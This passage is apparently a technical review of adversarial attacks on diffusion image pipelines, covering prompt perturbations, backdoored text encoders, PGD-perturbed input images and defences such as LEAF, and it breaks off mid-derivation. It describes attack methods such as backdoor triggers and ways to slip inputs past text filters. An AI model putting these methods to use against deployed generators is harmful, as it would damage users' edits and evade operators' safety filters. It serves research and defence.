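# Adversarial attack surfaces of diffusion pipelines and other multi-component generative models

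## The parts of a diffusion pipeline and who can attack them

A diffusion pipeline is the full chain of models and software that turns a prompt, and sometimes an image, into a generated image. Stable Diffusion and FLUX are two families of pipelines that each join a text encoder, an image autoencoder and a denoiser. Different teams often trained these parts at different times and on different data, and whoever runs the pipeline may add filters and adapters from elsewhere. In computer security, an attack surface is the set of points at which an outsider can feed something into a system or alter it. A pipeline of many parts has many such points, and a part usually cannot detect that its input has been corrupted.

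Most research on the subject concerns Stable Diffusion. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the model's open code and wide deployment. It gained more than 10 million users within two months of release. With open weights, researchers can calculate how the output responds to any change in the input, which a closed service does not allow. The evidence is therefore most extensive for models that are now several years old.

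### One editing request, from upload to result

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a bicycle and asks for the same bicycle in snow. A hosted service will usually screen the request before any image model runs. A prompt filter checks the text, and another classifier may check the photograph. The operator of the service chooses or trains these safety filters, but someone who runs an open model at home can leave them out.

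Ordinary image software then resizes the photograph to the dimensions that the denoiser expects, 512 by 512 pixels for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and often 1024 by 1024 for later models. Although this step has no learned weights, it can weaken a pattern that someone computed at the original size, because resizing mixes neighbouring pixels.

The pipeline processes the prompt separately. A tokenizer splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the text encoder turns each token into a vector, which has 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.5. That model's text encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. Stable Diffusion's developers kept CLIP's weights frozen.

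Meanwhile, the encoder half of the autoencoder compresses the resized photograph into a latent. For a 512 by 512 picture in three colours, Stable Diffusion 1.5 produces a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers in each cell, 48 times fewer numbers than in the picture. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, and listed as an advantage that one autoencoder, trained once, can serve many denoisers. This sharing can also help an attacker, because a perturbation that misleads the autoencoder may work on every pipeline built around it.

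The denoiser receives the latent and the text vectors. In the simplest kind of editing, the software first adds random noise to the latent, and the denoiser removes it over tens of steps, steering the result towards the prompt. A strength setting sets how much noise is added, and so how much of the bicycle remains. Another kind of editing, inpainting, also takes a mask that marks which region to keep. The organisation whose name is on the model normally trains the denoiser itself.

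After the last step, the decoder half of the autoencoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, that the autoencoder's reconstruction quality caps the final image's quality. A final safety filter may then check the image and withhold it. Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion*, count this filter and the prompt filter among the most widely used controls, and neither requires changing the generator's weights.

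The denoiser receives only the latent from the image encoder and the vectors from the text encoder, and no later part of the generator uses the original photograph or words. If either the latent or the vectors are wrong, the denoiser will produce the wrong result even when it works correctly.

Two kinds of add-on complicate the pipeline. A LoRA is a small set of low-rank weights that changes a model's behaviour without changing its original weights. Hobbyists publish LoRAs for particular styles or characters. An image prompt adapter lets the user supply a reference picture alongside the text. It converts the picture into vectors with its own image encoder and passes them to the denoiser.

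### Noise, loss and attention

The training recipe for the denoiser goes back to Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Take a clean latent z₀ and a sample n of random Gaussian noise. (The papers write ε for the noise; here that letter is reserved for the perturbation budget.) The noisy latent at step t is

zₜ = √ᾱₜ · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · n

where ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. Early on, zₜ is nearly all picture. With the schedule of Ho and colleagues, which runs to 1,000 steps, less than one percent of the picture's amplitude remains at the end. They worked on pixels, and Rombach and colleagues moved the same procedure into the latent space.

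During training the program picks a picture, a random step and a random noise sample, mixes them by the formula and has the network predict the noise from the mixture. The loss is the squared error of that prediction:

L = average of ‖ n − n̂(zₜ, t, c) ‖²

Here n̂ is the network's prediction and c stands for the text vectors. To generate an image, the software starts from noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the predicted noise. Each step takes the previous step's result as its input, so an early error carries into every later step.

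Most pipelines also amplify the influence of the text through classifier-free guidance. At each step the denoiser makes one prediction with the prompt and one with an empty prompt. The software then starts from the empty-prompt prediction and moves towards the prompted one by a multiple of their difference, commonly 7.5 times. This also amplifies the effect of any distortion in the text vectors on the image.

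Newer models, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, often use rectified flow. This method replaces the noising formula with a straight line, zₜ = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · n, where t runs from 0 to 1, and trains the network to predict the line's direction, n − z₀. This changes little for an attacker, because the denoiser is still a differentiable function of a latent, a time and some text vectors.

The text enters the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.5 through cross-attention:

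Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

The rows of Q (queries) come from positions in the latent. The rows of K (keys) and V (values) come from the tokens of the prompt, and d is the length of a query. For each position, QKᵀ gives every token a relevance score, the softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output is the weighted average of the token values. The weights sum to 1, so a meaningless token with a high score reduces the weight on "bicycle".

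Stable Diffusion 3 dropped this arrangement. Esser and colleagues put text tokens and image patches into one sequence and let each attend to the other, so the text representation changes as the image forms. Their denoiser is a transformer, the architecture behind language models. Earlier versions used a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the latent and expands it again.

### How the designs have grown

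Diffusion pipelines have added text encoders as their denoisers have grown. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) added a second CLIP-type encoder to the one in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Stable Diffusion 3 kept two encoders of that type and added T5, a Google language model trained only on text. FLUX.1 uses one CLIP encoder and T5, according to *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025). HiDream-I1 has four text encoders, the most of any model in the overview in *Tuning Just Enough* (Chen, Jeong and colleagues, 2026).

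The number of text encoders has since fallen in at least one major family. Black Forest Labs' November 2025 announcement, *FLUX.2*, describes a rectified flow transformer coupled to a single vision-language model, Mistral 3, with 24 billion weights. Hugging Face's *Flux2*, the documentation for running the model in the Diffusers software library, confirms the single text encoder and says the smaller "klein" versions use Qwen3 instead. The klein versions have 4 and 9 billion weights and were released after the November launch, according to The Decoder's *Flux 2 small brings AI image generation and editing*. Qwen-Image also takes its text vectors from a vision-language model, according to *DiTailed* (2026). Two families are too few to establish where the field as a whole is going.

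| Model | Text encoders | Denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | One: CLIP ViT-L | U-Net, 0.86 billion weights |
| SDXL | Two: CLIP ViT-L, OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | U-Net, 2.6 billion |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Three: CLIP ViT-L, OpenCLIP ViT-G, T5-XXL | Transformer, 2 billion |
| FLUX.1-dev | Two: CLIP ViT-L, T5-XXL | Transformer, 11.9 billion |
| HiDream-I1 | Four, with a Llama 3.1 language model among them | Transformer |
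| FLUX.2-dev | One: Mistral 3 | Transformer, 32 billion |
| FLUX.2 klein | One: Qwen3 | Transformer, 4 or 9 billion |

A pipeline with fewer encoders can still have as large an attack surface. FLUX.2 accepts up to ten reference images in one request, and a stranger may have prepared any of them. Its Diffusers version can also rewrite the user's prompt before encoding it. It also accepts precomputed text embeddings in place of a prompt and latents in place of an image. If an operator let the public submit these precomputed inputs, outsiders could bypass the encoders and supply input that a text filter cannot check.

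### Who attacks, and when

The most useful way to sort attackers is by what they control.

| What the attacker controls | When the attack happens | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | While the model runs | Access to the text box, or a prompt that others will copy |
| The input image | While the model runs | An upload, or a picture that somebody else will upload |
| The reference image | While the model runs | A picture that a user will pick as a model for style or content |
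| The weights of one part | Before installation | An altered encoder, denoiser or LoRA that others will download |
| The training data | Before or during training | Pictures and captions that a developer will collect |
| The model repository | Before installation or on loading | Files that the loading software will trust |

An attack on a running model affects one request at a time, and the operator can in principle detect it when the request arrives. An attack that alters a model file before installation affects everyone who uses that copy until someone replaces it, and a repository such as Hugging Face can spread the altered file to many machines. Flaws in the loader are more serious, since they may let a downloaded model file run code on the user's computer.

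In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants hidden behaviour in the weights that stays inactive until a prompt contains a trigger. Chen and colleagues describe an attacker who can retrain one or more text encoders but has no access to the rest of the pipeline or to the encoders' original training data. That is a modest requirement, because users swap text encoders in and out as standard modules. The trigger can also enter a prompt without the victim typing it. Chen and colleagues note that people paste prompts from untrusted sources and that prompt-rewriting tools can insert rare strings.

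Training data also goes through several processing steps before it reaches the model. For Stable Diffusion 3, Esser and colleagues removed sexual content, images with low aesthetic scores and near-duplicates, then used an even mix of original captions and captions from CogVLM, a vision-language model. A doctored image has to pass those filters, and a machine-written caption may replace its doctored one. But the captioning model is also another upstream component that someone could tamper with.

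The person who computes a perturbation need not be malicious. Artists and photographers add protective perturbations to their own pictures so that AI tools fail to edit or imitate them. The mathematics is the same as in an attack, and the target is someone else's editing tool.

Attackers differ in what they know about the model as well as in what they control. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, a grey-box attacker knows some of its parts, and a black-box attacker knows only its inputs and outputs. Researchers use these terms loosely. Chen and colleagues call their attacker white-box although it has no access to the denoiser, while Wei and colleagues use grey-box for an attacker who can read the U-Net's intermediate output at every step but not its weights. An attacker without access to the target can still compute the attack on a similar open model and hope that it transfers, meaning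 that it also works on the target. Transfer is more plausible when the pipelines share a public encoder.

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues call an attack untargeted if it makes the image depart from the prompt, and targeted if it gets forbidden content past the safeguards. In other research on adversarial examples, "targeted" covers any attack that aims at one chosen output.

### Projected gradient ascent

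Nearly all the image attacks rest on one algorithm. The attacker wants a picture x′ that looks like the original x but makes some part of the pipeline go wrong. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) states the goal for a chosen module f and a prompt p:

maximise ‖ f(x, p) − f(x′, p) ‖₂ while no pixel value changes by more than ε

In words: push the module's output as far as possible from its normal value while staying within the perturbation budget ε. Projected gradient ascent does this in small steps:

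xₖ₊₁ = clip( xₖ + η · sign(gₖ) ), with clip holding each value between x − ε and x + ε

Here gₖ is the gradient, which shows whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the distance, and η is the step size. The software computes the gradient by working backwards through the network, so the attacker needs the weights of that part or of a substitute. A second clip keeps the values within the valid range for an image. Many papers call this method projected gradient descent (PGD), whether it climbs or descends. Because the distance is zero at the unaltered picture, the attacker starts from a small random change to it.

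With a budget of 0.10, a pixel that starts at 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1 can range from 0.40 to 0.60. If its gradient is +0.003, the sign is +1, so a step of 0.01 moves the pixel to 0.51, which needs no clipping. A gradient of +3 would move it by the same amount, because only the sign is used. If the sign stays positive, the pixel reaches 0.60 at the tenth step, and clipping keeps it there in later steps. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* used this budget and step size, with 15 iterations.

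The meaning of a perturbation budget ε depends on the pixel scale. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.1 equals about 25 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Many diffusion models rescale pixels to run from −1 to 1, where a change of 0.1 equals about 13 levels. The same ε = 0.1 in two papers may therefore allow quite different amounts of visible damage.

The compute and memory an attack needs depend on which part it targets. The image encoder runs once per edit, so its gradient takes little compute. The denoiser runs many times, and a gradient through the whole loop needs a great deal of memory. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* used 15 denoising steps to compute its attacks and 100 to test them. Prompts are difficult to attack for a different reason. Words can't be changed by small numerical amounts, so the attacker has to search over tokens or a continuous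 substitute for them.

### What the measurements miss

Image editing, unlike classification, has no single correct answer, so papers rely on indirect scores to evaluate it.

The CLIP score measures how well a generated image matches its prompt. It is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the two, often multiplied by 100. In *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models*, unattacked edits by Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 34.74, and the most damaging attack lowered the score to 29.89, so a drop of a few points can mean a ruined image. The score does not compare the output with the uploaded photograph. If a perturbation made the editor discard the user's bicycle and paint a new one in snow, the edit would have failed, but the CLIP score could stay high. When the pipeline's own text encoder is a CLIP model, the score may also fail to reveal a weakness in CLIP.

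LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares two images. It passes both through a pretrained vision network and sums the differences between their internal activations at several layers, using weights fitted to human judgements. A score of zero means no difference. Researchers use LPIPS to measure how much the edit of an attacked image differs from the edit of the clean image. A large distance shows only that the edits differ, and the edit of the attacked image could be just as good. Diffusion models also produce different images from different random seeds, so both edits need to use the same seed.

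Fréchet inception distance, or FID, compares two collections of images. A network called Inception turns every image into a feature vector, and the score is the distance between two Gaussian distributions fitted to the collections, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A lower FID is better. The score doesn't measure the quality of any single image or how well an image matches its prompt, and it depends heavily on the set-up. Ho and colleagues' model scored 3.17 against the training images and 5.24 against the test images. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* reports 167.9 for edits made without any attack, on a benchmark of only 500 image and prompt pairs, whereas FID is usually estimated from many thousands of images. The paper's scores are therefore meaningful only in comparison with each other.

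When Podell and colleagues let users choose among four models, SDXL with its extra refinement stage won 48.44 percent of the votes and Stable Diffusion 1.5 won 7.91 percent, but neither FID nor the CLIP score reflected this improvement. A defence that leaves FID unchanged may therefore still make the pictures look worse to people.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, as judged by a stated test. Of the four measures, it is probably the hardest to compare between papers. The judge may be a classifier, a threshold on the CLIP score or a person, and each makes different mistakes. Some studies count a prompt as a success if any one of several generated images passes the test, which raises the rate without improving the attack. For a backdoor, the rate covers only prompts that contain the trigger, so it needs to be paired with a measure of how the model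 behaves on clean prompts. A model that produced the attacker's target for every prompt would score 100 percent, even though users would quickly notice and stop using it.

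## Small prompt changes that mislead the text encoder

Words in a prompt can't be adjusted in small steps like pixel values, but in 2023 two research groups found different ways to attack prompts. One group searched for a few extra characters to add, using only the text encoder. The other turned the choice of words into a continuous problem and computed gradients through the whole pipeline. Both aimed to produce images that didn't match the prompt, such as a bicycle scene with no bicycle, rather than forbidden content.

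### A search that never runs the image generator

Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, assumed a grey-box attacker who has CLIP's public text encoder but knows nothing about the denoiser. The attacker may append one extra word of up to five characters. With x for the original prompt, x′ for the altered one and τ for the text encoder, the goal is:

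minimise cos( τ(x), τ(x′) )

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The attacker expects that if the altered prompt's vectors no longer resemble the original's, the resulting image won't resemble the original image. The search takes little compute because it never generates an image. Zhuang and colleagues compare it with an earlier attack that needed 10,000 queries to the image model for each adversarial prompt.

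The study used three search methods. Greedy search picks the five characters that lower the similarity most. A genetic algorithm keeps 20 candidate strings and mutates them over 50 generations. The third method adapts PGD to select tokens.

A targeted version tries to erase one object and leave the rest of the scene alone. To erase a young man, the attacker has ChatGPT write ten simple scenes that end with "and a young man", then deletes that phrase from each. Subtracting the vector of the shortened sentence from that of the full one gives a difference dᵢ for each pair. The attacker keeps coordinate j only if the differences agree in sign:

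Iⱼ = 1 if | Σᵢ sign(dᵢⱼ) | > 0.9 · n, otherwise 0

With n = 10, a coordinate is kept only if all ten signs match. The search then minimises the same cosine similarity over the kept coordinates, which Zhuang and colleagues call steerable key dimensions.

They tested both versions on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 20 prompts and ten images per prompt. These are the average CLIP scores, without the usual multiplication by 100:

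| CLIP score of the image against | No attack | Random characters | Greedy | PGD | Genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original prompt (untargeted) | 0.277 | 0.271 | 0.255 | 0.226 | 0.203 |
| The object to erase (targeted) | 0.229 | 0.223 | 0.204 | 0.189 | 0.186 |

Random characters had almost no effect, so the damage comes from the search rather than from extra characters alone. The score compares each image with the original text, so the misleading characters are never part of the input to the CLIP model that computes it. The targeted row covers only the erased object. Zhuang and colleagues offer example pictures to support the claim that the rest of the scene survives.

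These strings are hard to interpret. In one case, adding a five-character string beginning with "E" to a prompt about a bicycle against a brick wall produced robots. Zhuang and colleagues suspected that "wall" and "E" had combined into the film title *WALL-E*. But the score was 0.293 with no addition, 0.297 with a plain "E" and 0.291 with "WALLE", compared with 0.217 for the five-character string. The film title may contribute to the effect, but the other four characters clearly matter.

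### Choosing words with gradients through the whole pipeline

Three months later, Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, targeted the finished image directly. Their white-box method replaces or adds whole words but keeps the noun that names the main subject. It uses a technique called the Gumbel-softmax to get the gradient it needs for choosing words.

For each open position in the prompt, the program stores a trainable score ωᵢ for every word i in the vocabulary. It adds random noise gᵢ from a Gumbel distribution and converts the totals into weights:

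wᵢ = exp((ωᵢ + gᵢ)/T) / Σⱼ exp((ωⱼ + gⱼ)/T)

The text encoder receives the weighted average of all the word vectors. If two words have totals of 2 and 1, a temperature T of 1 gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27, a blend that no real prompt could contain. At T = 0.1, the leading word takes more than 99.99 percent of the weight, so the blend is nearly a real word's vector. The weights still vary smoothly with the scores, so gradients can flow from the image back to the scores.

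At each of 100 search steps, the program generates an image, and a CLIP classifier assigns it to one of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. The program then adjusts the scores to lower the classifier's confidence in the right class. One penalty uses a language model to keep the prompt fluent, and another keeps its meaning close to the original. Finally, the program draws 100 prompts from the learned distribution and keeps those whose images the classifier gets wrong.

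| Prompts | Random changes: success | Learned changes: success | Similarity to original text, random / learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ("A photo of" and a class name) | 79.2% | 91.1% | 0.69 / 0.72 |
| Long (descriptions by ChatGPT, up to 77 tokens) | 41.4% | 81.2% | 0.94 / 0.84 |

The 91.1 percent success rate is less impressive than it looks because random changes to short prompts succeeded nearly as often. The gap on long prompts is stronger evidence, although the learned changes also altered those prompts more. When Du and colleagues removed both penalties, success on long prompts rose to 91.3 percent but text similarity fell to 0.37. The same CLIP classifier guided the search and scored the results, so some successes may be the classifier's mistakes rather than the generator's. The prompts also spoiled images from Midjourney and DALL-E 2, but the evidence for this is a set of examples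 with no success rate.

The paper's account of how the images fail will probably stay useful longer than the rest of it. Some subjects take shape earlier in the denoising than others, and the faster one can determine the outline of the image. When "peafowl" replaced "peak" in a prompt about a mountain, the mountain disappeared. Subjects with similar outlines tend to merge. "A silver salmon and a feather" produced a feather in the shape of a fish, while a salmon and a magician did not merge. Added words can also change the meaning of an ambiguous word, so adding "and a ball" to "a photo of a bat" turned the animal into sports equipment. Word position matters too. In a description of clogs, replacing "footwear" with "pistol" produced a pistol, but replacing "Dutch" with "pistol" still produced clogs.

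### Is the text encoder to blame?

Zhuang and colleagues traced the problem to CLIP's text encoder. *CAHS-Attack* (2025), which combines a genetic algorithm with a tree search over prompts, reaches the same conclusion. Du and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way. They encoded the mountain and peafowl prompts separately and then joined the vectors, so the encoder could not confuse the two, but the mountain still vanished. They also ran the first few denoising steps with the salmon prompt before switching to the feather prompt, and the feather grew into the salmon's outline. Both failures arise at least partly in the denoiser.

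*Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also argues that its attack does not act on the text encoder alone. The attack is black-box and uses only errors that people really make, such as typos, look-alike characters and phonetic misspellings. The survey *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) still classifies both studies as attacks on the text encoder, and says that robustness research had examined only such attacks. Changing only the prompt can't show whether the encoder alone is responsible, because every change reaches the denoiser through the encoder. An experiment like the separate encoding is needed to distinguish the effects of the two components.

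It is also somewhat unclear what counts as a failure. Zhang and colleagues object that Gao and colleagues put typos into keywords such as "astronaut" and "horse", and question whether the picture should stay the same when the keyword has changed. They prefer subtler errors, such as a doubled letter, in less important words. Du and colleagues' bat example is open to a similar objection, since a person who reads "a bat and a ball" will also think of sport. The failure is clearer when the prompt "a photo of a zebra and a giraffe" produces a picture with no zebra.

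In early 2024, *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks* steered images towards a chosen object or style, which is harder than degrading them. *ProTIP*, also from early 2024, estimated, with statistical guarantees, how robust the model is to small random errors rather than deliberate attacks. This estimate is more relevant to an ordinary user who mistypes, because the worst possible typo is rare.

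### Video generators, T5 and Llama

In *T2VAttack* (December 2025), Li, Min and colleagues studied the same question in text-to-video models and tried the query-free attack on encoders other than CLIP. They name autocomplete plugins as one way an altered prompt could reach a user.

Their own attacks are black-box and score the finished video. The substitution attack deletes each word in turn to find those that matter most, then replaces up to three of them with synonyms from a lexical database. The insertion attack tries 64 random candidates and puts one word in front of the prompt. The meaning score is the cosine similarity between the original prompt and the video in a joint text and video model, rescaled so that 0.364 becomes 100. The motion score is the amount of movement between neighbouring frames.

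As a comparison, Li and colleagues re-ran the five-character attack of Zhuang and colleagues against each model's own text encoder and reported the strongest of its three search methods. The scores for meaning were:

| Video model | Text encoder | No attack | Query-free attack | Synonyms | One inserted word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | CLIP | 81.1 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 56.0 |
| CogVideoX | T5 | 79.8 | 77.0 | 52.7 | 55.1 |
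| Open-Sora | T5 | 80.1 | 77.7 | 54.5 | 50.0 |
| HunyuanVideo | Llama | 83.0 | 82.2 | 58.8 | 61.6 |

The attack did very little against T5 and a language-model encoder, but this is weak evidence that they are more robust, because it also did very little against ModelScope's CLIP encoder. Looking into why, Li and colleagues found that on ModelScope the query-free strings moved the prompt's embedding about as far as the inserted words did. The average cosine distance was 0.14 to 0.26 for the strings, depending on the search method, and 0.21 for the inserted words. But for any one method, the distance had almost no rank correlation with the damage to the video (0.08 at most). A large shift in the embedding is apparently not enough unless it is in a direction that the rest of the pipeline responds to.

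Single-word changes did much more harm, whichever encoder the model used. One inserted word cut Open-Sora's motion score from 67.9 to 5.5, leaving the video almost still. Li and colleagues credit HunyuanVideo's built-in prompt rewriting with neutralising the insertion attack, but the model's motion score still fell from 72.1 to 42.2.

These drops should be discounted somewhat. The insertion attack keeps the worst of 64 videos, as judged by the same score the paper reports. On ModelScope, the average drop in meaning grew from 11.9 points with 8 tries to 25.1 with 64. Some of the synonyms also change the request. One example replaces "panda" with "ailurus", the scientific name for the red panda's genus, so a video of a red panda would be correct. Other failures are hard to explain this way. Changing "drinking" to "drink" in a prompt about a panda in a Paris café removed the panda.

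The T5 and Llama results are for video. They may not apply to Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX.1, because both models condition their denoisers on CLIP and T5 together.

### Training an encoder to ignore typos

A spelling corrector in front of the model is the obvious defence, but earlier work on text classifiers found such correctors easy to break. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, changed the encoder itself. Their method, LEAF, is a form of adversarial training: it attacks the model during training and teaches it to withstand the attack. For each caption S, the objective is:

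minimise over θ: the sum over captions of max ‖ f₀(S) − f_θ(S′) ‖², where S′ differs from S by at most k characters

Here f₀ is the original CLIP text encoder, which stays frozen, and f_θ is the copy being trained. The program searches for the typo that most distorts the copy's output, then adjusts the copy so that its embedding of the misspelled caption matches the original encoder's embedding of the clean one. Because the target is always the original's output, the new encoder can be used in an existing Stable Diffusion pipeline without retraining the denoiser.

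Finding the worst typo for every caption would be slow, so LEAF tries a space at 50 random positions, keeps the most damaging position, and then tries 50 random characters there. On a small CLIP model, this took 3.2 seconds for a batch of 128 captions, compared with 15 and 118 seconds for two versions of a more thorough attack, and the resulting encoders were about equally robust. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also excluded typos that create a new English word. Without that rule, attacks turned "bear" into "beer" and "stop" into "shop", and the generator correctly drew what the new word described.

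To test image generation they used the same goal as Zhuang and colleagues, minimising the cosine similarity of the embeddings, but changed characters anywhere in the caption. They computed the attack afresh for each encoder, so the hardened one did not merely face typos meant for another model. A separate CLIP model scored the images against the original captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs:

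| Characters changed | SD 1.5, original encoder | SD 1.5, hardened | SDXL, original encoders | SDXL, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.50 | 31.00 | 31.90 | 31.80 |
| 1 | 27.53 | 27.96 | 28.33 | 29.37 |
| 2 | 22.96 | 25.23 | 24.65 | 27.14 |
| 4 | 17.42 | 20.25 | 19.07 | 22.45 |

Changing two characters in a caption lowered Stable Diffusion 1.5's score by 8.5 points with the original encoder and 5.8 with the hardened one, so the defence prevented about a third of the damage. For a single change the benefit was slight, and on a second set of captions, Flickr30k, the model scored a little lower with the hardened encoder than with the original (30.37 against 30.72). The embeddings improved far more than the pictures, so, as in the video experiments, they are an imperfect guide to the output. After two changes, the average similarity between the embeddings of the clean and altered captions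 was 73 percent with the hardened encoder and 33 percent with the original.

Hardening the text encoder lowered scores on clean prompts slightly, by half a point on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a tenth of a point on SDXL. Training took 30 passes over 80,000 captions on a single A100 graphics card. Outside image generation, replacing the original text encoder with the hardened one reduced the larger CLIP model's accuracy at classifying ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.4 to 73.4 percent.

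The bigger limitation is that the work covers a narrow range of encoders and attacks. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained only CLIP encoders and did not study attacks that swap or insert whole words, the kind Du and colleagues and Li and colleagues used. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also changed at most four characters in their image tests, while Zhuang and colleagues allowed five.

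## Perturbed input images and the dispute over which module fails

A picture uploaded for editing passes through the encoder, the denoiser and the decoder. An attacker can use projected gradient ascent to find a change to the picture that people barely notice but that ruins the edit. In 2023 two research groups attacked Stable Diffusion this way and disagreed about which part fails. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* identifies the denoiser as the weakest part. Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Effective Protection Against Diffusion Based Mimicry Through Score Distillation*, conclude that the encoder is the weakest.

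If the encoder is the weak part, one perturbation should work on every pipeline that uses that encoder, and replacing the denoiser wouldn't stop the attack. If the denoiser is the weak part, an attacker may need a new perturbation for each new denoiser.

### Attacking one module at a time

*On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* reports attacks on eight modules of Stable Diffusion 1.5, each designed to push one module's output as far as possible from normal within the budget of 0.1. For modules inside the U-Net, which run at every denoising step, the loss covered all steps. The test set contained 100 photographs with five prompts each, and the edits used a strength of 0.7.

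The table includes peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares two images pixel by pixel and is higher when they are more alike. Here the two images are the edit of the attacked picture and the edit of the clean one. A more damaging attack produces a lower CLIP score, a lower PSNR and a higher FID.

| Module attacked | CLIP score | PSNR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 33.82 | 15.58 | 172.5 |
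| Layer after the encoder | 34.54 | 16.19 | 168.2 |
| U-Net: ResNet blocks | 29.89 | 11.82 | 206.3 |
| U-Net: self-attention | 32.37 | 14.91 | 206.2 |
| U-Net: cross-attention | 34.48 | 16.22 | 171.3 |
| U-Net: feed-forward layers | 31.72 | 13.49 | 190.1 |
| Layer before the decoder | 33.17 | 13.39 | 202.8 |
| Decoder | 34.14 | 15.05 | 184.0 |
| None (random noise added) | 34.18 | 15.49 | 179.0 |
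| None (clean picture) | 34.74 | – | 167.9 |

The attack on the ResNet blocks, the convolutional blocks of the U-Net, did the most damage on all three measures. The attack on cross-attention did almost nothing, and the paper suggests that this is because the prompt dominates that module. In the table, every attack except those on cross-attention and the layer after the encoder lowered the CLIP score more than random noise did, although the text states that all of them did.

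Oddly, the optimised attack on the encoder lowered the CLIP score by only 0.36 more than random noise did, and it did slightly less damage than the noise as measured by PSNR and FID. This is poor evidence that the encoder is robust, because either the attack failed to find the encoder's weaknesses or the edit covered up the damage.

### Semantic and textural losses

Xue and colleagues wanted to protect pictures from AI imitation, and they studied three existing tools for the purpose, AdvDM, PhotoGuard and Mist. These tools rely on two losses. The semantic loss of an altered picture x′ is

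L_S(x′) = average over t and n of ‖ n̂(zₜ, t) − n ‖²

where zₜ is the latent of x′ after the software adds the noise n. This is the denoiser's own training loss. Training lowers it by changing the weights, and AdvDM raises it by changing the picture. The textural loss is

L_T(x′) = − ‖ E(x′) − E(y) ‖²

where E is the encoder and y is a target picture of the attacker's choice. Raising L_T pulls the latent of x′ towards the latent of y, and it requires only the encoder. PhotoGuard, in the version that Xue and colleagues tested, uses the textural loss alone, and Mist combines the two.

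Their first evidence against the encoder is the size of the change in the latent. They ran 100 iterations with a budget of 16/255 on anime pictures, artworks, landscapes and portraits. On a common scale, the largest change in the latent could be ten times the largest change in the pixels. This was true of all three tools, including AdvDM, whose loss measures the denoiser's error. They do not give the ratio for random noise, which would show how much of this amplification comes from the attack.

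They then passed the perturbed images through the encoder and decoder without any denoising. The decoded images had the same blur, false colours or target pattern as the finished edits. The denoiser had apparently passed on damage already in the latent.

In the most direct test, Xue and colleagues skipped the encoder and perturbed the latent itself to raise the denoiser's error, with a budget nearly ten times their pixel budget. The predicted noise remained reasonable. In further trials with budgets of up to 256/255, the edits still resembled the input latent. The evidence for this test and for the decoded latents is example pictures.

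A shortcut in the calculation also supports their view. By the chain rule, the gradient of the semantic loss is

average of λ(t) · (n̂ − n) · (∂n̂/∂zₜ) · (∂zₜ/∂x′)

where λ(t) is a weight for each step. The third factor describes how the denoiser's prediction responds to its input, and it is the expensive one. Xue and colleagues left it out, a technique called score distillation. Memory use fell from about 16 to 8 gigabytes and the time per picture from about 65 to 30 seconds. At three edit strengths, the FID of the edits was 252, 254 and 297 with the full gradient and 243, 257 and 299 with the shortcut, against 62, 73 and 84 for clean pictures. The attack therefore needs the denoiser's output but not its derivatives.

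Lowering the semantic loss also ruined the edits by making them blurry, and 53 survey participants ranked this protection above the others. Xue and colleagues suggest that lowering the loss moves the picture towards an average of the training data, which would look blurred. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that the attack works by confusing the denoiser. If an attack can work while making the denoiser's predictions more accurate, a large prediction error cannot be common to all these attacks.

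Attacks on the encoder alone did well in the tests. At the mildest edit strength, PhotoGuard raised the FID to 342, compared with 252 for AdvDM. The LPIPS results were less consistent. At the strongest setting, AdvDM's edits were further from the reference than PhotoGuard's (0.632 against 0.578).

### Why a loss on the U-Net does not isolate the U-Net

The two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. In the module-by-module experiment, the attacker changes pixels, and the change must pass through the encoder before it reaches the U-Net. For a loss on the ResNet features f, the gradient is

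∂L/∂x′ = (∂L/∂f) · (∂f/∂z) · (∂z/∂x′)

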